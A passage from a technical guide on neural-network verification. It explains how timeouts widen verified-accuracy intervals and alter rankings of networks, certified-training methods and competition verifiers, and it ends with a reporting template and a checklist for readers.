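The interval describes the 1,000 pictures tested. For a claim about all pictures of the same kind, sampling error widens it by about 3 points at each end, to roughly 47–73%. Testing 10,000 pictures would reduce that error to about 1 point, but unsolved queries would still add 20 points to the interval's width unless the extra pictures were easier to verify. Beyond some sample size, it is better to spend computing time on the unsolved queries than on new ones.

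Rerunning a random sample of the unsolved queries can be enough. Suppose 50 of the 200 are rerun with a much longer limit, giving 30 proofs, 5 counterexamples and 15 timeouts. Between 60% and 90% of the sample is then robust. If the same holds for all 200, the true robust accuracy is between 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62% and 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68%, give or take two or three points for sampling error. This is an estimate, so it should be reported alongside the guaranteed interval and cannot replace it, but unlike dropping the unsolved queries, it uses evidence about them.

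### How wide the interval is on real networks

In their study of early termination, Kaulen and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images for five networks, so their counts of solved queries give U/N directly. The 5x100 network classifies 960 of the 1,000 MNIST digits correctly. With 600 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN leaves 92 of these unsolved, VeriNet 380 and Oval 530. The interval is therefore 9.2 percentage points wide for α,β-CROWN, 38 for VeriNet and 53 for Oval.

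| Network | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x100 | 9.2 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| 8x100 | 18.0 | 44.6 | 56.0 |
| Conv Big | 1.1 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Conv Small | 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| ResNet 2B | 8.4 | 12.7 | not run |

The published counts do not separate proofs from counterexamples, so they give the width of each interval but not its position. If three quarters of each verifier's answers on 5x100 were proofs, the same network's verified accuracy would be 65% with α,β-CROWN, 44% with VeriNet and 32% with Oval. Verified accuracy depends on the verifier, the time limit and the machine as well as the network.

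If several verifiers have run on the same inputs, a report can pool their answers, counting an input as proved if any verifier proved it and as refuted if any found a valid counterexample. On 5x100, pooling would leave at most the 92 inputs that α,β-CROWN missed, and fewer if VeriNet or Oval solved any of them.

The same calculation does not work for the other six benchmarks in the study. On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN left about half of the queries unsolved, but the benchmark excludes easy images, so the unsolved queries are a much smaller share of all test images.

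Early termination also widens the interval, though the increase can be small. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, VeriNet's interval on 5x100 would widen from 38 to 41 points, and its computing time would fall from 67 hours to 3.3. For α,β-CROWN, the interval would widen from 9.2 to 12 points, and the time would fall from 31 hours to 15. Three extra points may be acceptable in a first look at a network, but they could easily change the result of a comparison between two networks.

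### Comparing two networks

Suppose a verifier proves 50% of the inputs robust for network A and leaves 15% unsolved, while for network B it proves 55% and leaves 1% unsolved. B has the higher verified accuracy, but A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, and B's is between 55% and 56%. If more than 40% of A's unsolved inputs are robust, A is more robust than B.

A lead in verified accuracy settles which network ranks higher only if it is larger than the trailing network's unsolved share. The leader's own timeouts do not matter, since resolving them could only increase its lead. Here B leads by 5 points and A has 15 points unsolved, so either network could rank higher.

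With 1,000 inputs per network, A would be certain to rank above B after another 61 proofs, or below B after another 101 counterexamples. The obvious next step is therefore to continue A's 150 unsolved runs, since B's 10 can hardly affect the comparison.

B may still be the better choice for someone who needs a proof for each input before acting on the network's answer, since more proofs will be available for B. Verified accuracy is the right measure for that purpose, but the five-point lead is not evidence that B is more robust to adversarial inputs.

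This mistake is likely because how a network was trained affects how often verifiers time out. Adversarial training, which teaches a network on images that an attack has altered, usually makes it more robust but also harder to verify. On one small MNIST network, Bosman and colleagues counted 69 times as many timeouts after one form of adversarial training (FGSM) as after ordinary training, and 59 times as many after another (PGD). Counting those timeouts as failures hides part of the improvement in robustness. By contrast, they found that a convolutional network became faster to verify after training with DiffAI, a method that builds the verifier's approximations into training.

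Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the perturbation radius, even when few queries time out. Among the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, one called net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images at a radius of 0.012, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024. At 0.04, net fell to 49% and relu_4_1024 to 66%.

### Would rankings of certified training methods survive?

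Certified training tries to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust, so its researchers depend heavily on verified accuracy figures. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared the leading methods, which train with interval bound propagation (IBP), a way to compute limits on each neuron with very little computation. They call verified accuracy "certified accuracy".

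Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos mainly criticize how earlier comparisons tuned the methods. Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered pictures against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single setting. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings of every method and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of settings for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. Recent advances turned out smaller than earlier papers had suggested. SABR generally did best where accuracy on unaltered pictures was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

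Timeouts add another uncertainty to such a front by turning each point into a vertical bar from V/N to (V + U)/N. One setting certainly beats another only if its ordinary accuracy is at least as high and the bottom of its bar is above the top of the other's. The bars will overlap more often when the differences between methods are smaller.

Five percent of the runs behind the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark timed out. If the trailing network in a comparison has that share of timeouts, solving them could raise its verified accuracy by up to five points, so a lead of less than five points does not settle which network has the higher verified accuracy. A one-point lead settles it only if less than 1% of the trailing network's queries are unsolved.

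That test is strict because it allows for the worst case. Suppose both networks have 5% of inputs unsolved and one leads by one percentage point. The order is wrong only if the robust share of the trailing network's unsolved inputs is more than 20 percentage points higher than the leader's. That seems fairly unlikely for two networks trained in similar ways, so small leads may often be right. They are much less reliable when one network has many more timeouts than the other, as may happen when a network from certified training is compared with one from adversarial training.

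The search for good settings can also favour easily verified networks. Complete verification takes too long to run on every candidate, so Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used a fast incomplete verifier during the search and a complete one for the final assessment. The search could therefore pass over a network that is just as robust but whose robustness can only be proved with branching.

### Dropped timeouts in circuit discovery

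Some researchers do exclude queries that time out. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They wanted each circuit's output to stay provably within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region. To check this, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network and ran α,β-CROWN on it, with a limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per query.

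They compared these provable circuits with circuits found by the usual method, which tests only sampled inputs. "For fairness", they left out any batch of inputs for which the check on the sampling-based circuit timed out. This removed 1% of batches on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs (GTSRB) and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for steering aircraft. When they varied the tolerance, the average share removed on TaxiNet rose to 8.6%.

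Dropping those batches changes the results little. On TaxiNet, the published share of sampling-based circuits that were robust is 9.5%. Including the dropped batches gives an interval of 9% to 14%.

A second set of tests lost more batches to timeouts. Every neuron outside a circuit needs some value, which is 0 in zero patching and the neuron's average in mean patching. Hadad and colleagues checked whether circuits found in these two ways still matched the network when the outside neurons took any values that nearby inputs could produce. They dropped a batch if either check timed out, and for CIFAR-10 they allowed these final checks 120 seconds. The intervals below include the dropped batches and may be somewhat too wide, because one of the two checks may have finished on a dropped batch.

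| Images | Dropped | Zero patching, published | Interval | Mean patching, published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12% | 58.0% | 51–63% | 55.7% | 49–61% |
| TaxiNet | 2% | 57.1% | 56–58% | 63.3% | 62–64% |
| GTSRB | 6.2% | 38.0% | 36–42% | 40.5% | 38–44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 46.4% | 32–63% | 33.3% | 23–54% |

On CIFAR-10, zero patching appears to lead by 13 points, but the intervals overlap so much that either kind of patching could be better. TaxiNet is the only dataset where the timed-out queries could not change the order, but the lead there is small compared with the sampling error from about 100 batches.

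The paper's main conclusion is much safer. All of its provable circuits passed, while at most 64% of the others could have passed in any of these tests, even if every dropped batch had succeeded. Counting timeouts as robust is the cautious choice here because it works against the claim that ordinary circuits often are not robust. Verified accuracy is a claim of robustness, so the cautious choice there is to count timeouts as not robust.

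Timeouts can affect claims from the same analysis differently. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* includes a search for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a classifier's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. If the verifier times out when the search tries to release a pixel, the pixel stays in the set, just as it would if the verifier had found a counterexample. The final set is still certain to be sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels, so it is no longer certain to be minimal.

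### Brackets from radius searches

One can also search for the largest radius at which each picture is safe, which Bosman and colleagues call the critical ε, instead of fixing the radius. For most of their MNIST networks, they searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. A proof that a picture is safe at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius, so a binary search needs only about a dozen queries per picture.

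If every query finishes, the search might end with a proof at 0.011 and a counterexample at 0.013. If the queries from 0.013 to 0.019 instead time out and the smallest counterexample found is at 0.021, the search ends with a bracket from 0.011 to 0.021. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end as the safe radius and call the width of the bracket the verification gap.

Timeouts or other failures widened the bracket for only 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs across twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks. Other networks were much harder, as these results on test images show. The grid step was 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for traffic signs.

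| Network | Training | Brackets widened by failures | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | Ordinary | 5% | 0.002 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 35% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 76% | 0.012 |
| | DiffAI | 73% | 0.006 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 98% | 0.037 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | Ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 85% | 0.029 |

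The share of widened brackets can be misleading unless the gap is reported too. On the adversarially trained fully connected MNIST network, failures affected a third of the images, but the average bracket was barely wider than one grid step. On the convolutional network, failures made the average bracket eighteen grid steps wide. Bosman and colleagues saw a clear benefit from adversarial training in only one of their convolutional MNIST networks, and suggest that large gaps may have hidden a benefit in others.

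On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, verification gave no answer at any radius for 62% of the images. Bosman and colleagues excluded this network from further analysis. They also declined to add images chosen for being easy to verify, because that would have biased the results.

Brackets contain enough information to calculate the accuracy interval at every radius. Suppose five pictures have these brackets:

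0.005–0.031, 0.011–0.013, 0.015–0.025, 0.019–0.021 and 0.027–0.029.

At a radius of 0.017, the last two pictures are robust, the second is not, and the first and third are unsolved, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 80%. Repeating this at each radius gives a lower and an upper curve for each network, and two networks can be ranked at any radius where the bands between their curves do not overlap. Plotting only the lower curve could make a network with many timeouts look less robust than it is.

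After a timeout, a search can also try an easier radius. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a timeout leaves both ends of the bracket unchanged, and the next query moves closer to one of them. With a bracket from 0.010 to 0.050, the search starts at 0.030. If queries keep timing out, it tries 0.020, then 0.040, then 0.015. When it finds a counterexample, it moves the upper end to that counterexample's distance from the picture, which may be well below the radius it was testing.

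Even so, the search narrowed the bracket to the target width of 0.001 for only 160 of 1,000 MNIST images, or 185 when it reused learned clauses. An average over only the images that reached the target would leave out more than 80% of the test set, and the images it included were probably among the easiest.

### A reporting template

With the entries below, a reader can calculate the interval, change the denominator or check a comparison. The numbers continue the invented example from the start of this section.

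| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and property | CIFAR-10 classifier, label unchanged within 2/255 |
| Test inputs and how they were chosen | 1,000, the first in the test set |
| Misclassified without any change | 100 |
| Refuted by the attack | 180 |
| Refuted by the search | 20 |
| Proved robust | 500 |
| Unsolved, by reason | 200: 185 timeouts, 10 memory failures, 5 "unknown" |
| True robust accuracy | 50.0% to 70.0% |
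| Same, at half the time limit | 47.0% to 70.4% |
| Same, at double the time limit | 51.5% to 69.8% |
| Verifier, version and settings | α,β-CROWN, with the release and configuration file |
| Time limit and hardware | 600 s of wall-clock time, one GPU, 28 cores |

For a radius search, the table should list the lower and upper bounds on each image's radius instead of the counts. A paper that compares networks should give the full table for each network, using the same inputs and time limit.

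If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "Within 600 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 50.0% of the first 1,000 test images robust at radius 2/255 and left 20.0% unsolved, so between 50.0% and 70.0% are robust."

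## Comparing verifiers under a time limit

On the 5x100 digit classifier, the accuracy interval was 9.2 percentage points wide with α,β-CROWN and 53 points wide with Oval, so the choice of verifier can matter as much as the choice of network. People usually choose a verifier by running several on the same queries and comparing one summary figure for each. The ranking can depend on how timeouts count toward that figure.

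### Five measures and one example

Suppose a verifier solves k of n queries within a time limit of L seconds, and its solved runs take S seconds in total.

| Measure | Calculation | What a timeout adds |
|---|---|---|
| Number solved | k | Nothing |
| Mean time on solved queries | S/k | Nothing |
| Mean time with timeouts at the limit | (S + (n − k)L)/n | L seconds |
| PAR2 | (S + 2(n − k)L)/n | 2L seconds |
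| Competition points | 10 per correct answer, −150 per wrong one | 0 points |

PAR stands for penalised average runtime, and the 2 means that each timeout counts as twice the limit.

Take two verifiers, A and B, and ten queries. These are the times in seconds that each would need, with a dash where it would need more than 1,000:

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
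| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 150 | 200 | 300 | – |
| B | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 400 | – | – |

The measures then give these results under three time limits, with the better figure in each pair in bold:

| Measure | A, 25 s | B, 25 s | A, 100 s | B, 100 s | A, 1,000 s | B, 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | **6** | 5 | 6 | **7** | **9** | 8 |
| Mean time, solved only | **2.0** | 14.0 | **2.0** | 24.3 | 73.6 | **71.3** |
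| Mean time, timeouts at limit | **11.2** | 19.5 | **41.2** | 47.0 | **166** | 257 |
| PAR2 | **21.2** | 32.0 | 81.2 | **77.0** | **266** | 457 |
| Points | **60** | 50 | 60 | **70** | **90** | 80 |

A solves more queries under the shortest and longest limits, and B solves more at 100 seconds. At that limit, which verifier has the lower average runtime depends on how timeouts are counted. B's solved runs took 158 seconds more in total than A's, but A had one more timeout. A has the lower average if each timeout counts as 100 seconds, and B does if each counts as 200 seconds. The averages are equal if each timeout counts as 158 seconds, or 1.58 times the limit.

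The factor of 2 in PAR2 is a convention. If running times follow a power law with an index α above 1, the runs that pass L take αL/(α − 1) seconds on average. This equals the PAR2 penalty of 2L when α is 2, and rises to 3L when α is 1.5. The average is infinite when α is 1 or less. PAR2 therefore underestimates how long it would take to solve every query when the tail is heavier than α = 2. PAR2 values from different limits also aren't comparable. A's PAR2 rises from 81 to 266 when the limit goes from 100 to 1,000 seconds, although A solves three more queries.

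A ranking also doesn't show how well the verifiers perform in combination. With a limit of 100 seconds, a user can run A for 5 seconds and then, if A has no answer, run B for the remaining 95. This combination solves seven queries with a PAR2 of 68.7, better than either verifier alone.

### Averages over solved queries

With a 1,000-second limit, A has a higher mean time on solved queries than B, although it is faster on every query except the seventh. This is because A solves query 9 in 300 seconds, which raises its mean, while B does not solve it, so the query is left out of B's mean. If A had also failed to solve query 9, its mean would have fallen from 73.6 to 45.3 seconds, making it look much faster than B.

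The same thing happened on 5x100. Oval's mean on solved queries was less than a third of α,β-CROWN's, but with timeouts counted at the 600-second limit, α,β-CROWN averaged about 118 seconds per query and Oval about 341. With PAR2, the averages were about 175 and 672 seconds.

Some papers average over only the queries that every verifier solved, so that all verifiers are compared on the same queries. In the example, this gives 45.3 seconds for A and 71.3 seconds for B, but it drops query 9, which most favours A. Adding verifiers also shrinks the common set, and one weak verifier can remove most of the hard queries. The average is useful when reported with the number of queries solved, since it measures speed on easy queries and does not measure the tail.

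### Scoring and results in the competition

Under the competition's 2025 rules, as Kaulen and colleagues describe them, a verifier gets 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets 0 for a timeout, an error or "unknown". The organisers divide each verifier's total on a benchmark by the highest total that any verifier achieved there and multiply by 100. A verifier with a negative total on a benchmark scores 0 there. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

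One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they count a proof as wrong if another verifier produces a valid counterexample.

The table shows the main-track results for 2025 and 2026. Both years used the same point values, but the highest possible score rose from 1,600 to 2,400 because the number of benchmarks rose from 16 to 24.

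| Verifier | Solved, 2025 | Score, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 | 1,991 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 | 1,776 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
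| Bright | – | – | 2,048 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 740.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 489.3 |

"Wrong" includes missing counterexamples. Vibecheck was a new entrant in 2026. Its team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Verifiers rank differently by score than by number of queries solved because every benchmark has the same weight. A query in cersyve, a benchmark of 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers, is worth up to 8.3 points of the final score, while one of the 1,080 safeNLP queries is worth 0.09. Bright solved more queries than NNV or CORA in 2026 but finished behind both because it took part in only 11 benchmarks.

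Penalties for wrong answers moved NeuralSAT from third place to fourth. It earned 9,630 points on safeNLP by solving 963 queries, but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong answers, so it scored 0 on that benchmark. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. Penalties also affected the top verifiers. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 queries and Vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and scored 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

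Whether an answer counts as wrong can depend on rounding. In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, once requiring each counterexample to violate the property exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, SobolBox, which relies on sampling rather than proof, went from 55 wrong answers to 437, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample whose outputs miss a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers cannot use it to penalise another verifier's proof.

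### What dropping the time bonus changed

Until 2022 the competition also rewarded speed. Under the rules described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), the fastest verifier on each solved query earned 2 extra points and the second fastest earned 1. Times below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal. Verifiers lost 100 points for each wrong answer.

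The bonus could outweigh that penalty. CGDTest looks for counterexamples by gradient descent, and Müller and colleagues note that it often called a property true when other tools could refute it. On a 2022 benchmark of CIFAR-10 images with smooth changes in brightness, it had 71 answers counted as correct and one as wrong, and 121 bonus points brought its score to 731. VeriNet solved 70 instances with no errors and scored 721. Without bonuses, and with the later penalty of 150, CGDTest would have scored 560 and VeriNet 700.

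*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers dropped the bonus and raised the penalty in 2023. Since then, an answer just before the limit has earned as many points as one in the first second. Developers can therefore add a slow opening stage without losing points, as long as it leaves enough time for the queries that need a search.

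The change also produces more ties. On one 2022 benchmark of digit classifiers, VeriNet and MN-BaB, a GPU verifier from ETH Zurich, both solved 71 queries, and only the bonus separated their scores of 817 and 804. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck tied at 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. One was ACAS Xu, where PyRAT also scored 100. On the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds and Vibecheck took 3.3 to 5.4. That difference would matter to someone with millions of easy queries, but it appears only in the raw times.

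### How the choice of queries shapes the result

Removing easy queries from a benchmark increases the unsolved share without changing the shape of the tail. Suppose a verifier leaves 100 of 1,000 queries unsolved and solves 800 of the others within a second. Removing those 800 raises the unsolved share from 10% to 50%. Beyond one second, the survival curve becomes five times as high, but its slope on a logarithmic plot stays the same. A high timeout rate on a filtered benchmark is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail.

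The ViT filter removed queries that a simple bound could settle or that a thorough attack, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, could refute. Nearly all the remaining queries need a difficult proof, so the benchmark separates strong verifiers well. However, its designers warn that it is poor at exposing wrong proofs, because hardly any query has a counterexample that another verifier could find.

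That weakness has already affected a ranking. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 79. Marabou received full marks, but the α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Gurobi, the solver Marabou relied on, could report that no counterexample existed when one did. In 2026 a verifier called ACT also reported 200 proofs out of 200, against 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its CIFAR-100 results give some reason for caution, since it found 35 proofs there and α,β-CROWN found 127. If anyone had found counterexamples to thirteen of ACT's ViT proofs, its ViT total would have been negative.

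The organisers divide each verifier's total by the best total, so ACT's result also cut α,β-CROWN's ViT score from 100 to 61.5. Removing ACT would not change the order of the other verifiers in 2026, but a doubtful result on one benchmark could decide a closer contest.

Removing the queries that one verifier solves quickly puts that verifier at a disadvantage. Suppose C solves 70 of 100 queries, 60 of them within 20 seconds, and D solves 60, including 40 of those 60. If the queries that C solves within 20 seconds are removed, C solves 10 of the remaining 40 and D solves 20, even though C solves more of the full set.

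Duong and colleagues used such a filter in their studies of NeuralSAT and VeriStable. They generated networks of varied size and shape with the tool GDVB, then removed the queries that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within a cutoff of 20 or 200 seconds, depending on the set. This is a reasonable way to find hard queries for testing changes to one's own verifier, as in the restart experiments, but a poor basis for ranking that verifier against α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, because the filter removed the queries those two solved quickly.

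The Challenging Certified Training benchmark includes, by design, many queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN still came first on it in 2026, solving 38 queries, while Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT solved 20. Because the selection put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, its lead is more convincing than the same lead on a random sample would be.

The VeriStable study also left out queries that no verifier in the comparison solved. This cannot change the verifiers' ranking on any of the five measures, because each of those queries adds the same amount to every verifier's total, but it changes how large the differences look. In the example with a 100-second limit, leaving out queries 8 to 10 raises B from 70% solved to 100%, and B's PAR2 lead over A grows from 5% to about 20%. The filter also hides the far end of the tail, where queries exceed the time limit for every verifier.

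### Applying a shorter limit to published times

Rerunning every competing verifier takes a lot of computing time, so researchers sometimes take published running times and apply a new, shorter limit. In the FocusBranch paper of November 2026, Deng and colleagues applied a limit of 1,800 seconds to published results from runs that had a longer limit. They report that, with up to five pixels changed, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier.

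If the times for single queries are available, results for a shorter limit can be calculated by counting any query that took longer than that limit as a timeout. Like cutting off a logged run early, this can give the wrong result for a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which may divide its time in proportion to the limit. The problem should be smaller for FocusBranch and the rivals it builds on, because they use sample computations to choose the plan with the lowest predicted running time, and that choice would probably be the same with either limit. But a rival's developers may have tuned other settings for the longer limit.

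Differences in hardware speed also affect the comparison. If the published runs used a machine half as fast, the fair cutoff for them is twice the new limit, or 3,600 seconds. A reader can check how much this matters by counting the published times between half and twice the new limit. If there are only a few, even a large difference in speed would have little effect on the comparison.

Researchers should also choose the new limit for a reason other than the results. If A's developers had published its times up to 1,000 seconds, B's developers could cut them off at 100 seconds and turn a 9–8 defeat into a 7–6 win, and both counts would be accurate. Also reporting the results at the original limit, or the number solved at every limit up to the new one, removes most of the freedom to pick a favorable limit. Nobody can apply a longer limit afterwards, because the published times do not show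 when the unfinished runs would have ended.

### A checklist for readers

1. Look for the number solved and the number of queries before looking at any average time. If the average covers only solved queries, recalculate it with timeouts at the limit, or at twice the limit for PAR2.
2. Check whether the ranking holds at half the limit, and at double the limit if the authors ran it.
3. Find out who chose the queries and which verifiers' results they used to filter them. Give more weight to a lead that the filter worked against.
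4. See whether the authors dropped queries that nobody solved, and put them back before quoting percentages.
5. Separate proofs from counterexamples. On a benchmark with almost no counterexamples, be suspicious of a verifier that proves far more than all the others.
6. Ask how the authors would have noticed a wrong answer, and what it would have cost.
7. For a total score, check how many benchmarks each verifier entered and how much one query in the smallest benchmark is worth.
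8. Compare the hardware, the number of cores and the treatment of start-up time, especially if some times come from an earlier paper.
9. If the authors shortened the limit on published times, look for the results at the original limit and a reason for the new one.
10. Count the queries that only one of the two verifiers solved. If one alone solved b and the other alone solved c, a difference smaller than about 2√(b + c) could easily be chance. A lead of 12 is convincing if the counts are 12 and 0, but not if they are 40 and 28.
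11. Look for repeated runs. One run per query does not show how much the counts would change with another seed.
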